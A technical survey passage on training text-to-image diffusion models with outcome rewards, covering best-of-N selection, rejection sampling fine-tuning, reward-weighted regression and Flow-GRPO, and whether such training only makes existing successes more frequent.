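Not everything that makes pictures more accurate shows the same early effect, as it would if early steps simply mattered more. Bhatnagar checked this with guidance, a common technique that pushes each step further in the direction of the prompt. With guidance on for only the first 8 steps, just 36% of its benefit remained.

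This result comes from one trained model on prompts chosen for their large gains, and it might differ for a model that had mainly learned to correct colours. The earlier studies Bhatnagar cites also disagree. One that swapped models during sampling also found that most of the change comes from the early steps, while another found reward training less effective at the earliest and latest steps.

The timing does fit the previews. Fan and colleagues used the same base model with the same number of steps, and by step 8 their judge could usually tell which layouts would succeed. The trained model had also made most of its contribution by then. It seems to make a different picture from the start, which would explain why the quality of the base model's attempt doesn't predict the result.

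The trained model may have learned what "left of" means in any sentence, or only how to react to those words in the fixed template of its training prompts. In both cases, the change would act in the first few steps, the previews would show the cup on the correct side by step 8, and most of the gain would remain after a switch to the base model. These methods can show when a success is decided, but distinguishing between explanations that predict the same timing requires changing the prompt.

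### Generators that write a plan before drawing

Some image generators do produce a readable trace. GoT-R1, the model that Gonuguntla studied, first writes a plan that lists each object with its attributes and the coordinates of a box to put it in. It then generates the picture as a sequence of tokens from the prompt and the plan. Its developers trained the planning with reinforcement learning, and part of the reward depends on how well the picture matches the plan.

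The plan helped determine the picture. In 94% of pictures, the relation between the objects matched the plan. Gonuguntla then swapped the two boxes in each plan without changing the rest of the text, and the share of pictures that matched the prompt fell from 75% to 48%. Swapping the colours in a plan also changed the colours in the picture. When the plan and the prompt conflicted, the model mostly followed the plan.

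This conclusion depends on the judge. Gonuguntla checked positions with an object detector, and people agreed with it on 81% of pictures. A popular alternative is to ask a vision-language model whether one object is to the left of the other. The version tested here agreed with people only 57% of the time, and its scores went up after the boxes were swapped. With that judge, the plan would have seemed not to affect the layout. Gonuguntla cites two benchmark studies which found that similar models' pictures poorly reflected their reasoning. For GoT-R1, at least, the apparent mismatch seems to come mostly from wrong plans and unsuitable judges.

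About one plan in five was wrong. The trace is useful here because a short program can compare the boxes with the prompt before the model draws anything. Of 300 plans for position prompts, 71 failed this check. Asking for a new plan up to five times fixed 48 of them and raised the share of correct pictures from 77% to 82%. Rewriting the boxes so that they matched the prompt and stood clearly apart raised it more, from 75% to 86%.

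The plan still doesn't show why the model chose that layout. Gonuguntla had the model plan the same layouts from two wordings, such as "X on the left of Y" and "Y on the right of X". The plans were correct 98% of the time with "left" but only 54% with "right". They were also correct more often when the first-named object belonged on top than when it belonged at the bottom. The likely reason is that the model tends to place whatever the prompt names first towards the top left.

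This is a milder form of the accident described in the previous section, where a model always puts the first-named object on the left. GoT-R1 doesn't ignore the direction word, because if it did, nearly all of its plans for "right" would have failed. But its 98% on "left" is partly due to the habit, and a correct plan looks the same whether the word or the habit produced it. The difference showed only when Gonuguntla reversed the wording.

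## Picking the best sample and training on it

A finished picture rarely shows why it came out right, so anyone using outcome rewards has to treat all correct pictures alike. They can still choose how to use the correct pictures and what to do with the failures. The simplest option is to keep a correct picture and leave the model unchanged. Three other common procedures change the model, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give each success and whether they use failures at all.

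### Best-of-N

1. Draw N pictures for one prompt, each from its own seed.
2. Score all of them with the picker.
3. Keep the picture with the highest score and throw the others away.

Picking the best sample discards the failures but doesn't change the network's weights, so the next request with the same prompt is only as likely to succeed as before.

Suppose a share p of seeds gives a correct picture. All N pictures fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so with a perfect picker the procedure succeeds with probability

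1 − (1 − p)^N

If a prompt succeeds on half of its seeds, four pictures give a 94% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds on 2% of its seeds, reaching the same chance takes about 137 pictures.

Selection also changes which pictures the user sees, and the KL divergence measures by how much. Rank all the pictures the model could draw for a prompt from worst (0) to best (1) by the picker's score. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of N draws tends to land near the top, with a probability density of N · u^(N − 1) at rank u. The divergence between these two distributions, using natural logarithms, is

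log N − (N − 1)/N

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence from the base model never exceeds this value. It can be much lower when many pictures tie. For N = 16 the bound is 1.84, but if the picker only separates passes from failures, the divergence on a prompt with a 50% pass rate is 0.69. The bound grows slowly, reaching 6.6 at N = 2,048. Best-of-N also can't make any picture more than N times as likely as before, because it can return a picture only if one of the N draws produced it.

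Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SANA 1.5*, raised N to 2,048. Their image model scored 0.81 on GenEval without selection and 0.96 with it. They first tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, but both gave the same picture different ratings on different runs and, when choosing among several pictures, strongly favoured whichever came first. They then trained a small vision-language model on two million examples to output yes or no for whether a picture matches its prompt. They compared the pictures in pairs. A yes beat a no, and if both pictures got the same answer, the one with the higher confidence score advanced to the next round.

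They also tried using the extra computation for more denoising steps per picture. This didn't correct mistakes, because an object misplaced in an early step stayed where it was. New seeds did help, which makes sense if the early steps determine the layout.

Flow-GRPO reaches about the same GenEval score, 0.96, with a single picture, although it uses a different base model. Selection takes far more computing time per prompt. At the speed Xie and colleagues report for one A100 graphics processor, 0.26 pictures per second, generating 2,048 pictures takes more than two hours. Their picker was also unusually well suited to the benchmark because it had trained on prompts written in GenEval's style, though not on the test prompts.

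### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies to a single prompt. Using an average success rate over many prompts gives an answer that is too high, sometimes by a lot.

On GenEval's position prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium succeeds with 16% of its pictures. If every prompt had the same 16% success rate, at least one of 16 draws would succeed for 1 − 0.84^16, or 94%, of the prompts. Zhang and Liu measured 60%. With 32 draws the formula gives 99.6%, and they measured 69%. With 128 draws the formula gives nearly 100%, but they found that 11% of the prompts remained unsolved.

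This is because success rates vary widely between prompts. Of the 100 position prompts, 31 had no success in 32 draws, 21 had one or two, 23 had between three and eight, and 25 had nine or more. More draws rarely help the last group, where a correct picture has usually turned up already, and the first group needs far more than 16 draws.

A made-up example with two kinds of prompt comes close to the real figure. Suppose half of the prompts succeed on 31% of seeds and the other half on 1%, so the average is still 16%. With sixteen draws per prompt, nearly all of the first half are solved but only 15% of the second, or 57% overall.

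Training is uneven in the same way, because a model that learns from its own correct pictures gets many for some prompts and none for others.

### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

1. Draw several pictures for each of many prompts.
2. Keep the ones that pass a filter, such as a minimum reward.
3. Train the model on the kept pictures, using the same loss as in its original training.
4. If desired, start again with the new model.

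Training moves the weights toward whatever reproduces the kept pictures. Failures never enter the training data, so they become rarer only because successes become more common. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, describe their version as repeatedly learning from best-of-K selection. They add that because drawing pictures and training on them are separate stages, someone can look through the filtered pictures before training and catch the judge's mistakes.

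With a pass-or-fail filter, the trained model would ideally draw from the base distribution with the failures removed and everything else scaled up to compensate. For a prompt with a 2% success rate, every correct picture would become 50 times as likely, and the correct pictures would keep their relative frequencies. Actual training uses only a sample of the correct pictures and falls short of this ideal.

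Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, connect this procedure to reinforcement learning. Suppose the aim is to maximise the average reward r minus a KL penalty of strength α. The best possible distribution is then the base distribution multiplied by exp(r/α) and rescaled. Rejection sampling can draw from it exactly by accepting each base-model picture with probability

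exp((r − r_max) / α)

where r_max is the highest possible reward. This is wasteful when the penalty is weak. With α = 0.1, a picture half a point below the maximum has a 0.7% chance of acceptance.

Developers therefore use cruder filters, such as keeping the best K of M pictures. Anil and colleagues prove that these filters also solve a KL-penalised problem exactly, but for a different reward. If a filter accepts a picture x with probability a(x), and a(x) rises with the reward, then the accepted pictures follow the distribution that maximises the reward

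α · log a(x)

under the same penalty. For a filter that keeps the best of M pictures, this works out as α · (M − 1) · log F(r), where F(r) is the share of base-model pictures that score below r. With a pass-or-fail filter, a failure has a reward of minus infinity.

The result is useful because there is no practical way to compute the probability that a diffusion model produces a given picture. Many denoising paths can lead to the same one. A policy-gradient method therefore can't apply the KL penalty directly to finished pictures. Some methods drop the penalty, and others apply it to the whole denoising path, which gives a value at least as large and often larger. Filtering has the effect of a penalty on finished pictures without computing any probabilities.

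The filter can also preserve variety. In experiments on generating molecules, Anil and colleagues kept only one copy of each successful molecule, so that a common solution couldn't crowd out the others.

Their main proposal, P-GRAFT, gives the reward to a partly finished output. They filter on the finished result as usual but train on the noisy version it came from, and only on the steps leading up to that point. When the model is in use, the base model completes the remaining steps. The drawback is that those later steps can turn a good start into a failure or a bad start into a success. For molecules, which count as successes if they are chemically stable, the remaining variance in the outcome was 0.134 at the start, 0.131 halfway through and 0.085 after three quarters of the steps. A molecule's success was therefore still almost entirely undecided at the halfway point, and a reward given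 there would mostly reflect what happened afterwards.

With enough samples this luck averages out, because the filter keeps each half-finished state in proportion to its chance of ending in success. Stopping early also helps, because the function the model has to learn is simpler closer to pure noise. The early steps look like a much better place to give the reward for picture layouts, which previews often show by step 8 of 40, than for molecules.

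### Reward-weighted regression

A filter treats a barely acceptable picture and an excellent one the same. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) turns the reward into a weight instead.

1. Draw pictures from the current model and score them.
2. Compute a weight w for each picture from its reward.
3. Train on all the pictures with the ordinary loss multiplied by w.
4. Repeat with the new model, or stop after one round.

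For a flow model, the loss on one picture x(0), blended with noise x(1) at time t, is

w · ‖v(x(t), t, prompt) − (x(1) − x(0))‖²

where v is the velocity that the network predicts and the part between the double bars is its error. A picture with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies with a weight of 1. RWR is therefore ordinary training on a collection in which high-reward pictures appear more often, and a network that fits this collection perfectly would draw from

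p_new(picture | prompt) = p_base(picture | prompt) · w / Z

where Z is a number for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the weight is the reward itself, the ideal solution is the base distribution multiplied by the reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, this is the same as rejection sampling fine-tuning.

Partial credit makes progress slower. Take a made-up reward that pays 1 for a correct picture, 0.5 for a half-right one and nothing for the rest, and suppose that 20% of the base model's pictures are correct and 40% are half-right. After one ideal round, the share of correct pictures is

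0.2 / (0.2 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5) = 50%

After two rounds it is 67%, and after five it is 94%. A pass-or-fail reward would bring it to 100% in a single ideal round, but here the half-right pictures still earn half the full reward, so their share shrinks only gradually.

Many versions of RWR use an exponential weight, exp(r/τ), where a smaller τ favors high rewards more strongly. A picture with zero reward still has a weight of 1, so it stays in the training data. If a success weighs ten times as much as a failure, each ideal round multiplies the odds of success by ten, and a prompt with a 2% success rate rises to 17%, then 67%, then 95%. Because the weights are never negative in any version, RWR can give failures less weight but never pushes the model away from them.

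Black and colleagues doubted that RWR is sound for diffusion models, because the standard argument for it requires the exact probability of each picture and the denoising loss gives only a bound on that. Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) answer part of this objection in *Diffusion Controller*. They prove that with exponential weights, the weighted denoising loss has the same minimum as training directly on samples from the KL-penalised optimum. RWR therefore has the right target, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a short run with few samples gets close to it.

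Ding and Jin (2024), in *Generative Diffusion Modeling*, trace the method to robotics, where Peters and Schaal proposed it in 2007 for operational space control, the problem of finding motor commands that move a robot's hand as intended. The diffusion version that Ding and Jin describe caps the weights so that one very high reward can't dominate a training batch. It can also subtract an average reward to make training more stable.

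Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a single round of this approach with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*. Their prompts tested several abilities, alone and together, as in "two green dogs in a city". They generated up to 60 pictures per prompt, and several people marked each one as good or bad. They trained a reward model to predict these marks and used its predictions to decide how much each picture counted in training. All the generated pictures came from the original model, so the data did not reflect any improvement in the new model.

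### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose a model draws 32 pictures for each of two prompts, an easy one that succeeds on 50% of seeds and a hard one that succeeds on 2%. On average, the easy prompt yields 16 correct pictures and the hard one yields 0.64. The hard prompt has a 52% chance of yielding none. If the model trains on every correct picture, 96% of its training data comes from the easy prompt, where it needs training least.

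This imbalance does harm in practice because all the prompts share one network and training stops after a limited number of updates, so most of the change benefits the easy prompt. The ideal solution treats each prompt separately, so with unlimited data even a few successes on the hard prompt would raise its success rate to 100%.

Selecting within each prompt reduces the imbalance. Suppose the trainer keeps one correct picture per prompt, or none if every attempt failed. The easy prompt then contributes one picture and the hard one 0.48 on average, which raises the hard prompt's share of the data from 4% to 32%. Skipping prompts with no successes is important because always keeping the "best" of 32 would mean picking a failure, at random if the reward is pass or fail, and training the model to repeat it.

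However, per-prompt selection gives each lucky picture more influence. When the model trains on every correct picture, a success on the hard prompt has the same influence as any one of the easy prompt's 16. With per-prompt selection, it has as much influence as all 16 would have had together. Anything else in the picture, such as an unusual background, gains influence too. False passes also matter more. If the judge wrongly passes 1% of bad pictures, about a third of the hard prompt's passes are false, compared with 1% of the easy prompt's.

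### Flow-GRPO

Flow-GRPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, also compares pictures within a prompt. Unlike the other procedures, it makes direct use of failures.

1. Draw a group of pictures for one prompt with the noisy sampler, and record every step.
2. Score the finished pictures.
3. Give each picture an advantage, A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the network so that every step on the way to a picture with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every step on the way to one with a negative advantage becomes less probable.
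5. Continue with other prompts and the updated network.

Training makes a step more probable by moving the centre of its bell curve toward the noisy picture that the sampler drew, and less probable by moving the centre away from it. In the released model, the original weights are unchanged and all the changes are in a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices whose effect is added to that of the original weights.

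*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the full objective. Training maximises the average, over all pictures and steps, of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

Here ρ is the probability of the step under the current network divided by its probability under the network that generated the picture, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good step's probability has risen to 1 + ε times its original value, raising it further does not increase the first term until the next batch of pictures. The same is true of lowering a bad step's probability below 1 − ε times its original value. The last term is the KL penalty, with strength β.

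When the reward is pass or fail, subtracting the group's mean lets failures influence training. In the basic policy gradient that Black and colleagues describe, each step's contribution is multiplied by the reward, so a picture with a reward of 0 contributes nothing. Flow-GRPO subtracts the mean, which gives that picture a negative advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. If a share q of a group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each failure −√(q/(1 − q)). In a group of 32 with 16 successes, these are +1 and −1. If there is only one success, its advantage is +5.6 and each failure has −0.18. Adding up the sizes of all the advantages gives a rough measure of how strongly each prompt affects the update, which makes it possible to compare the rules on the easy and hard prompts:

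| Training rule | Easy prompt (50%) | Hard prompt (2%) | Hard prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| every correct picture | 16 pictures | 0.64 pictures | 4% |
| one correct picture per prompt, if any | 1 picture | 0.48 pictures | 32% |
| Flow-GRPO, total size of advantages | 31.5 | 6.0 | 16% |

Flow-GRPO falls between the other two. It strongly reinforces the single lucky picture, but prompts with an even mix of successes and failures have more influence on training, because they offer more to compare.

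When every picture in a group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no gradient. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models when every attempt at a prompt scores zero. The hard prompt gets no gradient from about half of its groups, just as with filtering.

In the extreme case, every seed leads to a successful picture and the user no longer needs a picker. Zhang and Liu describe this as best-of-N selection "compiled into the weights". Whether such updates can also produce successes that no group contained depends on what carries over from other prompts.

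These methods overlap. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes some that combine group-relative scores with weighted regression, which avoids computing the probabilities of the steps.

### Weighted training against policy gradients

Black and colleagues compared RWR with their own policy-gradient method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used three rewards: small file size, large file size and predicted beauty. The prompts were names of animals, 398 for the file-size rewards and 45 for beauty. They ran RWR for several rounds in two versions, one that weighted pictures exponentially by reward and one that kept only pictures above a reward threshold. For the same number of scored pictures, DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks. The two versions of RWR did about equally well, so weighting pictures by reward had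 little advantage over filtering them by a threshold.

Black and colleagues attribute DDPO's lead to its use of the individual denoising steps, whose exact probabilities are available, whereas RWR uses only the finished picture. The size of the lead is uncertain because Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, report that the original DDPO results came from a faulty implementation. A new run by Black reached a beauty score of 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 10 after scoring 50,000 pictures. The comparison also provides little evidence about rare successes, because file size and predicted beauty vary continuously, so every group of pictures has better and worse ones.

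Yang, Ryu and colleagues repeated the contest with the same base model and a reward that predicts human preference. Their policy-gradient method uses the same kind of clipped update as Flow-GRPO. They trained a LoRA adapter, a separate side network that corrects the base model's output at each step, or both. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the reward model preferred the trained model's picture to the base model's:

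| Part trained | Weighted loss | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | 61% | 90% |
| side network | 68% | 70% |
| both, trained separately and then combined | 71% | 93% |

The policy gradient is far ahead with the LoRA adapter but barely ahead with the side network, so the gap depends on which part of the model is trained as well as on the algorithm. The same reward model both trained the models and scored the results, so a high score mainly shows that a method is good at raising that reward model's score.

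The weighting in this experiment was also extreme. With the settings Yang, Ryu and colleagues list, a picture's weight works out to (1 + r − b)^2000, where r is the picture's reward and b is the average reward in the first training batch. A reward 0.001 above b makes a picture count about seven times as much as an average one. The baseline b was the same for all prompts, so if the reward model tends to give higher scores to pictures for some prompts, those prompts would dominate training much as the easy prompt did in the example. This may partly explain why the weighted loss did poorly, and using a separate baseline for each prompt would be a simple way to test this.

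Anil and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Training Stable Diffusion 2 with P-GRAFT raised its VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, by 8.81% relative to the base model, more than the policy-gradient methods they compared. The two studies used models and rewards too different for either result to overturn the other. P-GRAFT also changes two things at once by replacing the policy gradient with a filter and training only the earlier denoising steps. In Bhatnagar's experiment with two models sharing one picture, the first 8 of 40 steps were enough to keep 89% of the gain from reward training, so the choice of steps could matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

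## The argument that outcome rewards only make existing successes more frequent

Rejection sampling, reward-weighted regression and Flow-GRPO all learn from pictures that the model itself drew. A common argument concludes that such training can only make a model do more often what it already did sometimes. It has four premises:

1. The reward scores only samples that the model drew.
2. Within a prompt, an update moves probability between those samples, from failures to successes.
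3. A group with no success teaches nothing about success. If a share p of samples succeeds, a group of G samples contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G, which is 62% for p = 0.02 and G = 24.
4. With a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal solution raises the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount on every prompt, namely 1/β.

The trained model would then be the base model with selection folded in.

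In its loosest form, this conclusion is almost trivial. Bhatnagar points out that an image model gives every picture some probability, however small, so any success after training is an existing success made more frequent. The argument is interesting only when it limits how much more frequent a success can become, or on which prompts. The uniform shift in log-odds is one such limit, and it has a short proof.

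### Why the ideal solution shifts every prompt equally

Take one prompt. Let P₀(x) be the base model's probability of drawing picture x, and let r(x) be 1 if the picture is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training looks for the distribution P that maximises

J(P) = (average of r under P) − β · KL(P ‖ P₀)

The candidate solution is the reweighted base distribution from the previous section, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

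P\*(x) = P₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Writing out the divergence between P and this candidate gives

KL(P ‖ P\*) = KL(P ‖ P₀) − (average of r under P)/β + log Z

and multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

J(P) = −β · KL(P ‖ P\*) + β · log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore largest when P = P\*.

If the base model succeeds with probability p, then under P\* the correct pictures have a total probability of p · e^(1/β) / Z and the wrong ones (1 − p) / Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z. With p′ for the new success rate,

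p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Taking logarithms turns the factor into an added 1/β, which is the same whatever p was.

If the odds of success grow sixfold, a prompt with a 2% success rate rises to 11%, one with 16% to 53%, and one with 50% to 86%. Raising a prompt from 2% to 98% would require the odds to grow 2,401-fold. For rare successes, a sixfold increase in the odds has about the same effect as drawing six pictures and letting a perfect picker choose, since both multiply a small success rate by roughly six. In this sense, ideal training builds selection into the model.

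The proof places no lower limit on p. With a weak enough penalty, the ideal solution would turn a success on one seed in a million into a near certainty.

### Groups without a success

Actual training never sees the whole distribution, only groups of samples, and many groups contain no success at all:

| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups of 24 with no success |
|---|---|---|
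| 0.2% | 98% | 95% |
| 1% | 92% | 79% |
| 2% | 85% | 62% |
| 5% | 66% | 29% |
| 10% | 43% | 8% |

The ideal solution raises every nonzero success rate, but finite groups often give no information about rare successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) uses this gap to explain why a trained language model sometimes solves fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts. A group containing only failures does no direct harm, because all its advantages are zero. But updates from other prompts keep changing the same network, and they can make a rare success even rarer before any group includes it.

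Zhou's remedy was to draw eight samples per problem from the base model. If all eight failed, the method kept the trained model close to the base model on that problem instead of rewarding it. On competition mathematics, this worked better than ordinary training, both on the first attempt and with 256 attempts.

A group can also contain successes and still miss a rare kind of success. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. If a share μ of samples is correct and a share τ is correct in some unusual way, then a group of N samples produces an update but contains none of the unusual successes with probability

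(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Suppose half of a model's pictures are correct, and 2% of all its pictures are correct with an unusual layout. The probability that a group of samples produces an update but includes no correct picture with the unusual layout is 48% for groups of 2, 84% for groups of 8, 62% for groups of 24 and 8% for groups of 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the unusual layout. In a simulation with 10,000 correct answers, Plyusov and colleagues found that the total share of correct answers rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small fraction of them. Ideally, the correct answers would have stayed in proportion to one another. The correct layout that becomes standard may therefore depend partly on which ones happened to be sampled during training.

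### Later groups, early stopping and partial credit

Zhang and Liu work out that if updates only moved probability between a prompt's own samples, the success rate on that prompt could approach, but not exceed, the base model's chance of at least one success in about as many samples as training draws for it. They add that this limit is only a first approximation, because later groups come from an updated model. Progress speeds up as early updates raise a prompt's success rate, because fewer of its groups contain no success. If the rate rises from 2% to 4% and then to 8%, the share of groups of 24 with no success falls from 62% to 38% and then to 14%.

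This weakens the limit on the size of a gain, but multiplying the base distribution by several sets of weights in turn is still equivalent to reweighting it once by their product. Compounding on a single prompt also can't explain much when training seldom returns to that prompt. In Zhang and Liu's training runs, the model saw each prompt about once.

Training also stops before it reaches the ideal solution, and prompts approach that solution at different speeds. In a hypothetical model with a separate adjustable log-odds of success for each prompt, a plain policy gradient raises the log-odds at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's success rate. This value is 0.25 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 0.02 for one with 2%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as Flow-GRPO does, narrows the ratio to 0.5 against 0.14. If training stops early, the log-odds for hard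 prompts should have risen least.

Partial credit changes the ideal solution itself. The same derivation with a graded reward gives

shift = 1/β − log M

where M is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's wrong pictures. If every wrong picture earns zero, M is 1 and the shift is 1/β as before. If wrong pictures earn credit, they gain probability too, and the shift for fully correct ones shrinks. Position prompts are a case in point, because nearly three in ten of the base model's failures on them already earn 0.75. With 1/β = 4, a rough calculation puts the shift on these prompts at about 2 instead of 4.

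Partial credit, however, lets a model learn from groups in which every attempt failed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this directly with a small language model that produced a target sequence from a film-quotation task about 0.5% of the time. Pass-or-fail rewards did not teach the model the sequence, while a reward for partial progress raised its success rate to nearly 50%.

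The result is evidence against the premise that groups without a success are useless, but the extra knowledge came from the reward's designer, who knew what partial progress looked like. Flow-GRPO's reward gives no partial credit for layout, so it adds no such knowledge about positions.

### Testing for a uniform shift

Bhatnagar tested the uniform shift on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its released Flow-GRPO version, using 398 prompts with 32 seeds each. For every prompt he calculated the change in the log-odds of a correct picture, adding half a success and half a failure to each count so that a score of 0 or 32 didn't give an infinite value. He then averaged the changes, giving more weight to prompts with more precise measurements.

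The fitted shift was 1.80, which multiplies the odds by about six. But the shift varied widely between prompts, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of that variation. If the shift were exactly uniform, noise would explain all of it. Applying the fitted shift to every prompt predicted that the trained model would be right 61.5% of the time, but it was right 68.0% of the time.

The shortfall in accuracy is weaker evidence than the scatter. In simulations, the fitting method alone made the prediction about 1.7 points too low, and a different method gives a shift of 2.35, which matches the 68.0% by construction. The scatter is harder to explain. Prompts on which the base model was weak gained more, by a clearly larger margin than in simulations of a uniform shift. Early stopping would have produced the opposite pattern. Partial credit doesn't explain it either, since it should have limited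 the gains on the position prompts, which were large.

Bhatnagar also tried a formula that accounts for GRPO's division by the standard deviation. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is the language-model method that Flow-GRPO adapts. This formula fitted the data worse than the uniform shift and predicted an accuracy of only 49.9%.

A low starting accuracy did not always lead to a large gain. Training raised the base model's accuracy from 10% to 16% on pictures that had to show two kinds of object in given numbers, and from 14% to 73% on pictures that had to show coloured objects in a given position.

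None of the 398 prompts was in the training set, so their samples were never rewarded and training never moved probability between them directly. Everything that changed on these prompts came from rewards for other prompts. This counts against the argument even if, as a defender could reply, the uniform shift is an ideal that nobody expected real training to reach and uneven reweighting is still reweighting. Bhatnagar himself uses the uniform shift only as a point of reference, and notes that Flow-GRPO applies its penalty at each denoising step instead of to the finished picture.

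### What one prompt can teach another

The premises treat each prompt as if it had its own model, when in fact one network serves them all. Zhang and Liu write the effect of one update on another prompt as

change in log π(path′ | c′) ≈ η · ∇log π(path′ | c′) · ∇J(c)

Here c is the training prompt, J(c) is the model's average reward on that prompt, and path′ is a denoising path for a different prompt c′. The learning rate η sets the size of the update. Each ∇ lists how much a quantity would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. The dot product of the two lists is positive when weight changes that raise the reward on c also make path′ more probable. A correct path for c′ can therefore become more likely even if the model never sampled it.

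How much this matters depends on why the model fails on these prompts. If the base model tends to ignore words such as "left" and "above", then one change to the network could improve its outputs for thousands of prompts. Zhang and Liu suggest three conditions: many prompts share the defect, the model succeeds on at least some of them, and training includes enough of them. Position prompts meet all three, and they made up 41% of the prompts that Flow-GRPO sampled during training.

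Training on other objects doesn't fix a failure that comes from how the model interprets a single word. For example, the base model draws "a purple bear" as a toy, which the judge rejects, and it still draws a toy after training on cups and umbrellas.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a simple model of how prompts share strategies. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check. In the model, the trained system is a single mixture of strategies that every prompt draws on. Training multiplies each strategy's weight by an exponential of its average reward across the training prompts.

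Suppose an image generator has three ways of placing two objects. In 49.5% of pictures it puts the first-named object on the left regardless of the prompt, and in another 49.5% it puts that object on the right. In the last 1% it follows the word in the prompt. These numbers are made up, but the table shows what Liu's rule would do with them:

| Prompt | Success rate before training | After training on "left" and "right" | After training on "left" only |
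|---|---|---|---|
| left of | 50.5% | 80% | 100% |
| right of | 50.5% | 80% | 2% |
| above | 1% | 60% | 2% |

The middle column shows the results when the odds of following the word have grown 150-fold, and the last column shows them once the "always right" habit has disappeared.

When the training prompts mix "left" and "right", following the word in the prompt is rewarded every time and a habit of always choosing the same side only half the time, so training reinforces following the word. When every prompt says "left", following the word and always choosing left earn the same reward, and the habit stays dominant because it was far more common to start with. Outcome rewards can therefore separate skill from accident even when the process cannot be inspected, provided the accident fails on some training prompts.

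The success rate on the "above" prompts rises from 1% to 60% without any training on them. The odds of success grow 150-fold on these prompts but only quadruple on the "left" prompts. Bhatnagar also found larger shifts where the base model was weaker.

The argument holds for the general behavior of following the position word, which the base model already did sometimes and training made more frequent. It does not hold for individual prompts, because a prompt can improve without a single success of its own during training. Consistent with this, Zhang and Liu found that after training, position prompts that the base model had never solved in 32 tries did as well as those it had solved, while on other kinds of prompt the final success rate depended on the initial one. They did not measure whether the gradients for different position prompts point the same way, so the support for their explanation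 comes from its correct predictions.

Sharing can also make results worse, as the last column of the table shows. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain prompts, any update that raises the average success rate must lower the success rate on some prompt. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, concentrating on it doesn't lower the success rate on any of them. Liu concludes that reinforcement can't widen the range of problems a model can solve, but that conclusion depends on each strategy solving prompts the others can't. Following the word in the prompt looks much more like the case where one strategy is best on every prompt.

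### How many successful groups a new skill needs

Successes on different prompts may add up, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of them training needs. The paper used small language models that play text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit, with a key and a hammer beside it. The key normally works four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work.

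They trained the models from scratch on 9 million games, which let them set how often a player switched tools after two failures, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. There were nine obstacles like the chest, each with its own usual tool.

Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch tools for all nine obstacles and 138 learned to switch for none. When the switch appeared in the original games once in 232 decisions or less often, all 90 runs failed. Training even cut the small probability that the model had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

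Runs were more likely to succeed when more groups were expected to include at least one attempt that switches tools at the right moment and wins. This expected number could be calculated before training. When it was about 35, a run had an even chance of learning to switch. At 10 the chance was about one in ten, and at 80 about nine in ten.

The number of groups predicted success better than the number of attempts. With the same 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A second success in a group adds little, because one is enough to make the group's update favor the hammer. Repeating problems helped because each repeat adds another group. When the runs with groups of 256 went through their 400 problems eight times instead of once, all 10 succeeded.

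Training could sometimes reach even the rarest switches. For the switch that appeared once in 232 decisions, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried four and eight times as much training. The number of successes predicted from the count was 15.1 out of 20 runs, and the actual number was 15. Splitting a fixed amount of training into fresh starts reduced successes from 9 of 10 with a single run to 3 of 10 with eight restarts. This is consistent with early successes making later ones more common.

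The paper's title fits the premise that a model learns nothing from groups without a success, but its results also support the objection from sharing. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points, so it had to succeed with the skill on at least one obstacle but not on all of them.

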